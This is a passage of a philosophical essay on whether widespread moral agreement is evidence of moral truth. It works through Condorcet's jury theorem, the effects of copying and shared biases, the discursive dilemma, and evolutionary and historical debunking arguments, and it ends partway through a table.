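The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are. It follows that, among odd-numbered groups, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Similarly, a few tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth may easily come out mostly wrong, but this becomes very unlikely with enough tosses.

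Suppose 11 judges are each right with probability 0.6. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 11, multiplied by 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*). Adding up the results for *k* = 6 to *k* = 11 gives the probability that the majority is right, which is about 75%. The same sum for other cases gives:

| Accuracy of each judge | One judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
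|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Adding more judges makes the majority more reliable only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each free member of a slave society was a little more likely to be wrong than right about slavery, a large majority of them was almost certain to be wrong.

When we know how the judges voted, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. If the judges are independent and each has an accuracy of 0.6, each vote for a judgement multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A vote of six to five therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one judge's vote, while a unanimous vote of 11 has a ratio of 1.5^11, or about 86. If each judge's accuracy is 0.4, the unanimous vote has a ratio of about 1/86 and is strong evidence that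 the judges are wrong.

The theorem requires a correct answer that the vote itself does not create, but it does not require moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article allows for moral facts that a society has constructed, provided it constructed them before the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, exclude any view on which the judges' own opinions make an answer correct. The constitutive version of convergentism meets this requirement, because it holds that the opinions of ideal judges make a judgement true, not the opinions of the people in a survey. A crude relativism that counts whatever most people now think as right for them does not meet it, because the majority is then right by definition and there is no accuracy to calculate.

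### Copied judgements

Philosophers have discussed wide agreement as evidence mostly in connection with God. Common-consent arguments, which go back to antiquity, infer that God exists from the fact that most people believe it. People have used them in ethics too. According to the encyclopedia article *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, the theologian Richard Hooker appealed to humankind's common agreement to support his view that certain moral principles are immediately evident as obligatory.

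Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, examines the modest claim that widespread belief in God is some evidence that God exists, though other evidence may outweigh it. He thinks agreement supports a belief only if the belief's truth is part of the best explanation of the agreement. If ten people each work through a hard sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that the answer is 138. But if one person did the sum and the other nine copied the answer, copying explains why they agree, and the ten answers are no stronger evidence than the first alone.

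We often don't know whether people copied. Suppose five judges, each with accuracy 0.7, all call an act wrong. If they are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(0.7 / 0.3)^5 = 0.168 / 0.00243 ≈ 69

Now suppose there is an even chance that all five took their opinion from one source, which also has accuracy 0.7. The ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.168) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.00243) = 0.434 / 0.151 ≈ 2.9

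One judge alone has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, so the other four add very little. An even chance of copying reduces the value of their agreement by far more than half, because people who copy always agree, whereas five independent judges of this quality would all reach the true answer only 17% of the time. Their unanimity is therefore evidence of copying. If we also began with even odds that the judgement is true, learning that they agree raises the probability that they copied from 50% to about 85%.

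Even a small suspicion of copying matters:

| Chance that all five copied | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the judgement, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 99% |
| 1% | 32 | 97% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 87% |
| 50% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 100% | 2.3 | 70% |

If there is an even chance that the judges copied, a larger unanimous group can be weaker evidence than a smaller one. Agreement among three judges has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, but agreement among ten has a ratio of only 2.4. Ten fallible people would hardly ever all agree if each had thought the question through alone, so their agreement probably comes from copying.

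Unanimity is less suspicious on questions that people seldom get wrong. If each judge were right about cruelty 99% of the time, five independent judges would all be right 95% of the time, so their agreement would be no sign of copying. With an even chance of copying, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 194. A single judge this reliable would already give a ratio of 99, so the evidence is strong mainly because each judge is reliable. Ross can accept this, since he did not rest the basic principles on how many people agree with them.

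### Errors with a common cause

People can make the same mistake without copying each other. Kelly imagines that he has framed a butler for a crime so skilfully that everyone else reasonably believes the butler is guilty. Even if they all studied the evidence separately and carefully, Kelly should give their agreement no weight, because he planted the evidence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that the theorem needs the judges' opinions to be independent *given* the correct answer, so that once we know the answer, learning one judge's opinion does not help us predict another's. It would be a bad sign if their opinions were unrelated when we don't know the answer, because judges who are all good at finding the truth will tend to agree. This independence given the answer holds if the judges do not influence each other and the correct answer is the only thing that influences more than one of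 them. It can fail for trivial reasons. If sunny weather makes jurors lenient, then even when we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day was sunny, and so that the next juror will acquit.

Even when judges vote by secret ballot, their judgements can have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and conditions such as noise and heat. Moral judges may also share a religion, an economic interest, or dispositions produced by evolution or culture.

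We can estimate the cost of a common cause by asking how many independent judges would be as informative. Score each judge 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one, and suppose that, given the truth, the scores of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. This is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If one score has variance *v*, the average of *n* scores has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, while the average of *m* independent scores has variance *v* / *m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of judges:

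*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 1,000 judges with *r* = 0.1, the effective number of independent judges is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. A hundred judges are worth about nine, and no crowd with this correlation is worth more than ten. If the 1,000 judges came instead from ten societies of 100, with the same correlation within each society and none between them, they would be worth about 92. A pollster should therefore look for separate societies before adding respondents. The formula measures only how much the judges' average score varies by chance. If their accuracy is below one half, a higher effective number makes a wrong majority more likely.

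Few people believe that moral judges are independent. Suppose that 600 people out of 1,000 say that capital punishment is wrong and 400 say that it is not. If the judges were independent and each had a 0.6 chance of being right, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5^200, a number with 36 digits, and the poll would settle the debate. Nobody thinks a poll could do that. The assumed accuracy could be at fault instead, but even an accuracy of 0.51 would give a ratio of about 3,000, so the assumption of independence looks like the main problem.

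### Easy and hard questions

Holding the common causes fixed may not rescue the theorem. The more causes we hold fixed, the more plausible independence becomes, but the less plausible it is that judges do better than chance in every situation. Among jurors who have all seen the same evidence on the same sunny day, for example, the remaining errors may well be independent. But in some circumstances, such as a trial in which every witness lies, nearly all the jurors will be wrong.

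Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a theorem that allows for this. They call a problem easy if each judge is right about it with some probability *p* above one half, and hard if each is right with probability 1 − *p*. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. Suppose that 70% of moral questions are easy, with accuracy 0.6, and 30% are hard, with accuracy 0.4. One judge is right 54% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 about 60%, in a group of 101 about 69%, and in a group of a million 70%. If only 40% of the questions were easy, accuracy would fall as the group grew, from 48% for one judge to 40% for a million.

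When about 60% of a large group choose the same answer, they may be right about an easy question or wrong about a hard one. To tell which, we have to look at how people formed their judgements. For the free members of a slave society, slavery was plausibly a hard question, because their interests and their false beliefs about enslaved people biased them all in the same direction. It is difficult to think of anything that would mislead nearly everyone about the promise and the accident, though a critic of common morality might suggest a shared upbringing.

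### What isolated groups and lasting beliefs add

Kelly regards lack of independence as the best objection to the common-consent argument. Nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high and there were now more Muslims. He concedes that widespread belief in God is much weaker evidence than it would be if billions of people had reached it independently. But he denies that believers are just like people who copied the figure 138, and he gives two reasons that also apply to morality.

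One argument for independence is that fairly isolated populations arrived at religious belief without learning it from each other. If isolated societies also condemn cruelty for fun, their agreement can't all come from one teacher. Yet the history of slavery shows that isolation does not guarantee independence. Societies with little or no contact accepted slavery, probably because powerful people in each stood to gain from forced labour. Similar causes were at work in these societies, so their errors were not independent in the sense the theorem requires.

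Kelly's other reason is that beliefs persist. People may acquire a belief from a common source, but each can later give it up, and if most who reflect on it keep it, that is some independent evidence for it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they actually reflect. A pupil who copies an answer and hands it in without checking it has not confirmed it. Agreement about cruelty again meets this condition better than agreement about slavery did.

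Reflection often involves discussion, which can both lower and raise the value of agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion makes judges' opinions less independent because it gives them more sources in common. But it usually makes each judge more competent, since everyone gains information and perspectives that only some had before. It can also mislead them, as when everybody follows a bad opinion leader. Convergentists, who value agreement that has survived criticism, in effect assume that the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

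Independence also affects whether to trust a few good judges or many ordinary ones. Kelly notes that contestants on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* did much better by polling the studio audience than by phoning the friend they thought most likely to know. The opinion of a moral expert with accuracy 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9, but six independent people with accuracy 0.6 who all disagree with the expert have a combined ratio of 1.5^6, or about 11, for the opposite view. If the six took their view from one source, their combined ratio is only 1.5, and the expert's opinion is far better evidence. So Ross's preference for thoughtful people needs support from facts about how the others formed their views, as well as from the thoughtful being better judges individually.

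### Testing moral judges without an answer key

So far we have assumed how accurate the judges are, and we have no list of moral truths to check their judgements against. What evidence could show that moral judges do better than chance, without assuming the moral answers?

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a general reason to expect judges to be right more often than wrong on yes-or-no questions. A judge who was usually wrong would notice the failures, and could then do better by reversing every opinion. The argument works well for doctors, who often learn later whether a diagnosis was correct. It has little force in ethics, because people learn whether others approve of their moral judgements, and approval doesn't show that a judgement is correct. In a slave society, people would have learned that others approved of slavery.

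It is tempting to use rates of agreement instead. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of a long list of yes-or-no moral questions. Assume that they are independent given the truth, and that each has the same accuracy *p*, whichever answer is correct. They disagree when one is right and the other wrong, so

2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2

This equation has two solutions, *p* ≈ 0.89 and *p* ≈ 0.11. The judges may be right about nearly nine questions in ten or wrong about nearly nine in ten, and they would agree equally often either way. Adding more judges of the same kind would not show which, because the survey results would stay the same if everyone's accuracy changed from *p* to 1 − *p* and every correct answer were reversed. If the judges are not independent, they could agree on 80% of the questions while doing no better than chance.

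Consistency tests also avoid moral assumptions, but they can only show that judges are unreliable. If someone's verdict changes when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, one of the two verdicts must be false. A person who did this in 30% of cases could be right at most 85% of the time on average, but someone who never did it could still be wrong every time. We can also test whether judges know the nonmoral facts and reason well. These tests can expose many bad judgements, such as those that rested on false beliefs about enslaved people, but they don't show whether a well-informed person gives promises and injuries the right moral weight.

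Another approach is to test people on clear cases, and trust them on harder questions if they condemn cruelty for fun and would stop for the accident victim. This assumes some moral answers, though only ones that hardly anybody disputes. The bigger problem is that accuracy on clear cases may not carry over to harder ones. Many slave owners kept their promises to other free people and would have said that they detested wanton cruelty, so they could have passed the test and still been wrong about slavery.

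In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) argues that a test free of all such assumptions is too much to ask for. Nobody can show that human faculties as a whole are reliable without using those faculties. We can check memory against perception, and perception against the testimony of others, but each check relies on some faculty. Anyone who wants the truth therefore has to trust their own faculties before having proof that they work. Other people have much the same faculties, so consistency requires trusting them too, unless there is a reason not to. Another person's belief then gives us some reason to share it, and we have more reason if many people hold that belief independently.

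Zagzebski's argument makes it hard for someone to trust their own moral judgement while ignoring everyone else's. It is less helpful against someone who trusts human faculties in general but doubts moral judgement, including their own. She can reply that emotions are among the faculties we have to trust, and that the emotions which survive reflection are probably reliable. But she admits that the internal evidence for trusting emotions is less consistent and compelling than the evidence for trusting some kinds of perception, memory and reasoning.

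Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, reports a further worry, raised by the philosopher John Cottingham, that moral systems developed through so many historical accidents that people should be sceptical about their ability to identify moral authorities, and that the same accidents may have shaped the authorities. She answers that we can still recognise the wisdom of Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha, although they lived in very different times, and that the traditions around them protect their insights from changes in fashion. This is some evidence of independence, since the three taught far apart. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because we recognise these people as wise partly by our own moral standards, and because many followers of Jesus accepted slavery for centuries.

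### When majority judgements contradict each other

We can also check judges' reliability without already knowing which judgements are true. If their judgements contradict one another, they can't all be true. This check applies to majorities as well as individuals, and a majority's judgements can contradict one another even when each member's are consistent.

Suppose a guest breaks a promise to attend a friend's wedding in order to help a stranger with a sprained ankle. The friend had put a lot of pressure on the guest to promise, so there is some doubt about whether the promise was binding. Three judges agree that breaking it was wrong if and only if it was binding and the stranger's need did not outweigh it. They judge as follows:

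| | The promise was binding | The stranger's need did not outweigh it | Breaking the promise was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for the act to be wrong, and a majority denies that it was wrong. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) use a legal case with the same pattern, in which three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

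List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method of turning individual judgements on such linked propositions into group judgements can meet three conditions and still guarantee that the group's judgements are complete, consistent and closed under deduction, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. The conditions are that the method works for every combination of rational individual judgements, treats all people alike, and treats all propositions alike, so that the group's view of each proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition.

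A group can avoid the inconsistency by treating some propositions differently from others. It can vote on the conditions and deduce the verdict, which in the example makes breaking the promise wrong, or it can vote only on the verdict, which makes it not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that which method is better for finding the truth depends, roughly, on where the judges are more competent. A similar question divides Ross from Rawls, who started from verdicts. But Ross was not confident about how much a promise weighs, so he would not have put much trust in the vote on the second condition.

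Another way to avoid contradictions is to accept only judgements with very wide support. List and Pettit report that contradictions cannot arise if a group voting on *k* propositions accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. With three propositions the threshold is two thirds, and none of the propositions in the example exceeds it. With 50 it is 98%. The judgement that cruelty for fun is wrong might have even that much support, but most judgements about how to weigh competing duties would not, so the group would have no view on them. Near-universal agreement therefore has an advantage over a bare majority even when we know nothing about the judges' accuracy. A judgement that nearly everyone in a group accepts can be false, but it is less likely to contradict the other judgements that nearly all of them accept.

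### What would settle the matter

Researchers could settle much of the question about independence. They can ask people for their judgements before they discuss them, find out where they learned them, and measure whether people from the same society, religion or class agree more with each other than with outsiders. The most useful comparisons are between people who differ in whatever might have misled them, such as those who gain from a practice and those who lose from it.

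Reliability is harder to settle because it depends on what moral truth is. For a convergentist, judges are reliable if they tend to make the judgements that people would converge on under ideal conditions. Researchers can't observe that convergence, but they can give ordinary people more facts and the best arguments on each side, and count how many of their original majority judgements survive. If 90 out of 100 survived, including many that people had reason to give up, that would be a fair sign that actual agreement predicts better-informed agreement. A Rossian would be interested in the result but still ask each of us to reflect on the principles.

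A realist who thinks that moral facts do not depend on what anyone would conclude can't settle the matter this way. However many judgements survived, the survey could not show whether people are right 89% of the time or wrong 89% of the time. To tell which, the realist needs some reason to think that people make certain moral judgements at least partly because those judgements are true.

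## Whether truth is the best explanation of the agreement

In an inference to the best explanation, we accept the hypothesis that would best explain what we have observed. According to Hassan, an explanation is better if it accounts for more kinds of fact, fits what we already know, and makes few assumptions. To argue this way from moral agreement, a realist has to show that people's discovery of a moral truth explains the agreement better than the rival hypotheses do. Most of the rivals are debunking explanations, which account for a moral belief without requiring it to be true.

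A debunking explanation weakens the evidence that agreement provides for a belief, by making agreement more probable even if the belief is false, but it does not show that the belief is false. Suppose people come to agree on 80% of true judgements of some kind and 10% of false ones. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that a judgement is true from 50% to 89%. Now suppose that trade between societies would independently have produced agreement in 60% of cases, whether the judgement was true or false. People would then agree on 92% of the true judgements and 64% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4, and agreement raises the probability from 50% to only 59%.

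Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, gives the general form of a debunking argument. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief, the process does not track the truth, and so the belief is unjustified. To decide whether a process tracks the truth, Cofnas asks whether we can fully explain the belief without assuming that it is true. Another test is whether the person would have given up the belief had it been false, but this makes little sense if, as Ross thought, basic moral truths could not have been false.

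### The evolutionary argument

The best-known debunking explanation of moral belief is evolutionary. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses it against the view that some truths about what is good, right or a reason for action are independent of all our attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's judgements about what is good, right or a reason for action.
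2. If truths about these things are independent of our attitudes, then either this influence is unrelated to them or it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our judgements are probably off track.
4. If it is related, the explanation must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, which is a poor scientific hypothesis.
5. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how evolution is related to moral truth.

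Street supports the first premise by pointing out that people in many cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay good treatment, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish someone. Biologists can explain these tendencies by the advantages of helping relatives, who share one's genes, and of helping those who will help in return. Chimpanzees also seem to treat receiving food or grooming as a reason to help the giver. Street thinks that selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, rather than on complete moral judgements. She thinks that culture and rational reflection also shaped what people now believe.

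On the third premise, she compares relying on evolution to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. The trouble with the fourth is that parents who felt they ought to feed their children would have left more descendants whether or not there was any independent fact about what parents ought to do, so an ability to perceive such a fact adds nothing to the explanation.

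The argument casts doubt on some of Ross's data, because his *prima facie* duty to return services is almost identical to one of Street's examples. If this duty seems self-evident to thoughtful people because their ancestors gained from exchanging favours, they share a source of error that polling more people would not remove.

Richard Joyce draws a more radical conclusion, that our moral judgements are probably false. According to the lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), he argues from an evolutionary story about moral concepts, feelings and judgements that the judgements are unjustified, then adds further considerations to reach his conclusion. Joyce compares moral belief to a belief, caused by a pill, that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Anyone who learns that they took the pill should doubt the belief but has no reason to conclude that Napoleon won, which is why Joyce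 needs the further considerations. Someone who took the pill could also look up the battle in a history book, but there is no equivalent for morality.

The evolutionary premise is uncertain. Street calls her account speculative and says her conclusion follows if the account is roughly right. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses that she and Joyce rely on.

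### Whether other evolved creatures would disagree with us

Street says that realists must think we won a lottery. Evolution could have produced creatures with any of a huge number of moral outlooks, nearly all of them false if ours is true, and we have no independent reason to think ours won. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, points out that this argument works only if the creatures on other evolutionary paths would disagree with us, a premise that debunkers rarely state or defend. Communities that do not contradict each other could all be right, but if 1,000 communities contradict each other and none has better grounds than the rest, each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

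Creatures could have evolved to kill some of their infants, and they might describe this practice with a word that we are tempted to translate as "laudable". They would contradict us only if their word expressed the same concept as ours. Whether it does depends on what gives beliefs their content. On one influential approach, which Dogramaci calls Truth-Max, the correct interpretation of a creature's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible, within certain constraints. On that approach, the creatures' word probably expresses a different concept from "laudable", one that infanticide may well satisfy, so we can still think that infanticide is wrong. Dogramaci argues that disagreement doesn't follow either if the correct interpretation is instead the one that makes creatures as rational as possible.

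Rates of agreement cannot show whether judges are right 89% of the time or wrong 89% of the time. If Truth-Max is right and covers moral beliefs, it also gives us a reason to think they are usually right, because an interpretation on which people are wrong about nearly nine moral questions in ten would usually be a bad one.

This reply removes a reason for doubt, but it does not show that truth explains agreement. Communities that use the same words for different concepts, as on Moral Twin Earth, do not support each other's judgements. And even if most of a community's moral beliefs are true, we don't know which ones. Slave owners and abolitionists argued with each other in one language, so they presumably shared the concept of wrongness. The owners could still have been mistaken about slavery while most of their other moral beliefs were true. Dogramaci also aims only to defend realism, on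 the grounds that it is obvious that torturing a pig for pleasure is simply wrong.

### Whether constructivists escape the dilemma

Street thinks her argument doesn't count against constructivism. If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, then whatever shaped the attitudes also helped to shape the truth, so it is no coincidence that the attitudes match the truth. Convergentists can say the same if they hold the constitutive version, but not if they hold the tracking version, on which moral truths are independent even of what ideal judges would think.

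Evolution does not threaten the constitutive version if the ideal judges are human beings with full information and no errors in reasoning. Their common evolutionary history gives them similar starting points, which is a reason to expect them to agree, and a tendency that survives their reflection is part of what makes a moral judgement true. But Smith's 1994 theory required agreement among all possible rational beings, including creatures whose evolution gave them the opposite tendencies. It is hard to see why flawless reasoning would bring those creatures to our conclusions, so evolution is a reason to doubt that such a wide range of judges would converge. Street's own constructivism makes a person's reasons depend on what that person would judge after reflection, and Dogramaci notes that she now describes it as a form of relativism.

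### The spread of liberal values

Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that societies have been moving towards liberal values because those values are correct, and he thinks this history defeats the debunkers. He uses "liberalism" broadly, to mean an outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

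His evidence covers many practices. Medieval governments executed people for offences such as stealing cabbages, and used torture to investigate crimes, which most of the world has since abolished. Slavery was once legal in many societies and is now illegal in every country. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, but about half are today. Women began to gain the vote in many countries around 1920, and the British and French empires collapsed later in the century. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

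The murder figures are the weakest part of this evidence, because they measure what people do, not what they think is right. Cofnas points out that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although nobody thinks Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly. Changes in the law on slavery or voting are better evidence of changes in moral judgement.

Huemer argues that evolution cannot explain the trend towards liberal values. If these values had always helped people to reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, selection explains only the illiberal values of the past, and a liberal realist can welcome that. If they began to help only recently, the change came too fast for selection to explain it. Racial segregation laws in the United States, for example, lasted until the 1960s, and it is implausible that they ended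 because racists had fewer children.

Buchanan and Powell, whom Cofnas discusses, offer the subtler proposal that humans evolved to exclude outsiders when they seem to pose a risk of disease or competition, and to include them when conditions are safer. Greater prosperity could then change people's values without changing their genes. Huemer sees no reason to think that genes make people liberal only when they are secure, and remarks that aristocrats were secure but seldom liberal. Cofnas objects that the proposal does not explain the improved treatment of women, since men's reason for oppressing women was never that they saw them as dangerous outsiders.

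Appealing to culture doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Slavery might have ended because it suited farming better than industry, but Huemer asks why women's suffrage, democracy and opposition to torture spread in the same period. He thinks that explaining each change separately means accepting a large coincidence.

Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers, who are slightly less biased than their contemporaries. John Locke, for example, defended tolerance for other religions in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so they change society a little, and the next generation starts from there. Huemer claims that we could have predicted the end of slavery from three things: slavery is unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend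 to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. He does not claim that injustice physically causes anything.

Huemer's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. He supports it by comparing ethics with science and mathematics, where people also began with many errors and slowly converged. But in science we can often explain how the evidence corrected the errors. For ethics, he relies on his view that reason can discover moral truths, which is part of what debunkers deny.

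Huemer's argument also gives little support to treating moral agreement in general as evidence of truth. He allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may be knowledge, and he thinks most past societies agreed on badly mistaken values. His evidence is the direction in which moral opinion moves over centuries, so a survey taken at one time would be of little use to him.

### Explaining the trend without a coincidence

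Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, agrees that evolution cannot explain recent changes in values, and adds that debunkers such as Street never said it could. He argues that antirealists need not treat these changes as a coincidence, because they were not independent of each other. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and to racism developed together. Movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Societies also influenced each other by example, negotiation and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after negotiating it through the United Nations.

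Many societies also shared experiences such as the Second World War and went through similar changes in wealth, technology, education and health. If moral rules help people solve problems of cooperation, societies with similar problems should often arrive at similar rules. On this view, liberal values spread partly because they suited an industrial world in which people of different ethnicities constantly dealt with each other.

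Huemer also asks how people could have reasoned their way to more inclusive values without perceiving a moral truth. "We should respect outsiders" does not follow from "we should respect members of our tribe" without the further premise that there is no morally relevant difference between the two groups. Hopster answers that people dislike treating like cases differently. His example is a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. If a vegetarian friend asks what the difference is, the owner must either find a difference or change one of the two judgements.

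The answer is incomplete, because people can become consistent by changing either judgement. The dog owner could decide that dog fighting is acceptable. Hopster admits that the search for consistency has sometimes made societies less inclusive, and he relies on other causes, such as lessons from history, to explain the direction of change. A realist can ask what made those events lessons, since Europeans who lived through Nazi rule might have concluded only that they should be on the winning side next time.

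Hopster goes on to argue that the antirealist explanation is better than Huemer's. It covers periods when values became less liberal, whereas realists explain very little by saying that the Nazis were extremely biased. It also makes fewer assumptions, since realists need most of the same social causes as well as the perception of independent truths. Hanno Sauer, who used moral agreement itself as an argument against realism, also argues in *Moral Teleology* that realists cannot explain moral progress.

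These arguments count against independent moral facts, but not necessarily against the judgements. Hopster uses "antirealism" to cover constructivism as well as expressivism and the error theory. He says an important predictor of moral change is whether a society lets previously excluded people into its moral debates. A convergentist would see their inclusion as an improvement that should bring the society nearer to what ideal judges would think.

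### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas attributes the rise of liberalism to people defending their own interests, where Huemer credits reformers. No recorded group of nomadic hunter-gatherers lets one adult man give orders to another, and all of them have rules for sharing meat. On Cofnas's account, early humans overthrew their dominant males a couple of hundred thousand years ago because most people disliked being bullied. Hierarchies returned after agriculture began about 10,000 years ago, when large farming societies with armies destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. Most people still disliked oppression, but a king was much harder to overthrow than a bully in a small band. If Cofnas is right, modern liberalism is partly a return to older values.

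Hunter-gatherers were not liberal towards outsiders. In one survey of such societies, war caused between 8.3% and 59% of male deaths. Cofnas argues that they wanted peace but had no way to enforce it, since a group that laid down its weapons risked attack. He quotes a Yanomamö warrior who said his people were tired of fighting but could not trust the others. States could enforce peace, and about 13.4% of pre-Columbian hunter-gatherer skeletons show signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7% of skeletons from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities.

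Self-interest explains why oppressed people demand better treatment, but not why anybody else agrees with them. Cofnas explains this agreement by empathy, which grows as societies become more peaceful and people see less violence. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy for enslaved people, and many readers came to reject slavery. A realist might say that empathy is a way of perceiving wrongness. Cofnas replies that biologists explain empathy by the benefits of helping relatives and people who return favours, so the realist has to show that it also tracks moral truth. Empathy is a possible debunking explanation of the judgement that cruelty for fun is wrong, since few moral judgements depend so directly on feeling for a victim.

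Whether a judgement is undermined by coming from empathy depends on one's account of moral truth. Cofnas's argument is serious if moral facts are independent of human feeling. But Firth's ideal observer can vividly imagine everyone's situation, and Rawls's competent judges have sympathy with other people's interests. On views like these, a person who comes to condemn slavery by imagining the life of a slave has become a better judge.

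Cofnas also asks why revolutionaries who had discovered a moral truth would not apply it to everyone. The men of the French Revolution proclaimed equality but denied it to women, and Olympe de Gouges had to write a separate declaration of women's rights. Both accounts can explain this, because Huemer expects reformers to see only part of the truth, as Locke did. Attitudes to foreigners fit Cofnas's account slightly better. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought that their government spent too much on foreign aid, which took less than 1% of the federal budget, and 6% thought it spent too little. Huemer can reply that moral progress is unfinished, but he could explain almost any gap in it that way.

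Cofnas concludes that convergence in itself supports neither realism nor antirealism. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees about moral facts that don't depend on anyone's aims, but argues that Cofnas's history supports another kind of realism, in which moral truths are truths about what people have reason to do to achieve their own ends in the long run. Oppressed people do better under liberal rules, and because they tend to revolt, their oppressors often do better in the long run too. Arvan cites several theories that predict movement towards liberal values in different ways. David Gauthier argues that rational people who want the benefits of cooperation will accept only terms that treat everyone fairly. Peter Vanderschraaf uses models in which people who learn from repeated bargaining settle near equal shares.

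If liberal values are in people's long-term interest, then on Arvan's view self-interest tracks moral truth, and Cofnas's debunking explanation becomes a vindicating one. Arvan adds that historians could test these theories by finding out which mechanism produced the change. But a debunker can accept any of the mechanisms and still deny that morality consists in long-term self-interest. Both sides would then predict the same history, so historical evidence couldn't settle which is right. Arvan also concedes that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems throughout their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances. Most people who condemn slavery think it was wrong even for an owner who died rich and unpunished.

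### Pressure, conformity and convenience

Hassan objected to Smith that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth, which Hassan calls arational. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif reported in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgements converged when they had to describe the movements to the group. Hassan suggests that people may be even more afraid to stand out on moral questions, because others judge their character by their answers.

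Governments can produce agreement with rewards and penalties. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert. Later generations could grow up sincerely believing what their ancestors had accepted for convenience. Scandinavian nobles had political and economic reasons to adopt Christianity between the eighth and twelfth centuries. Sometimes people value agreement for its own sake, as when a football team needs all its players to wear the same colour and doesn't much care which.

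Realists reply that such causes might explain isolated agreements but not a worldwide trend. Hassan answers with genealogies, which trace present values to earlier social conditions. Nietzsche, for example, thought that Europeans came to value equality and compassion because these values protected the weak and let them take revenge on the strong. If he was right, belief in equality would keep spreading as long as it served those purposes. Hassan says that the possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine the argument for realism, and does not defend Nietzsche's account itself.

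That is too strong, because a merely possible rival makes little difference to the evidence. In the example about trade, a rival cause that would have produced agreement in 60% of cases lowers the likelihood ratio from 8 to 1.4, but one that would have done so in only 5% of cases lowers it to about 5.6. Debunkers therefore need rivals that are probable. Shaun Nichols, whom Hassan quotes, complains that there are too many good explanations of the origins of moral norms and too little historical evidence to choose between them, which gives both debunkers and their opponents a reason to be cautious.

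### Telling the explanations apart

Three kinds of historical evidence could help to choose:

| Evidence | If facts and arguments changed people's minds | If interest, power or imitation did |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opinion changes after new facts or arguments spread, even while the practice still pays | Opinion changes when the practice stops paying or its victims gain power |
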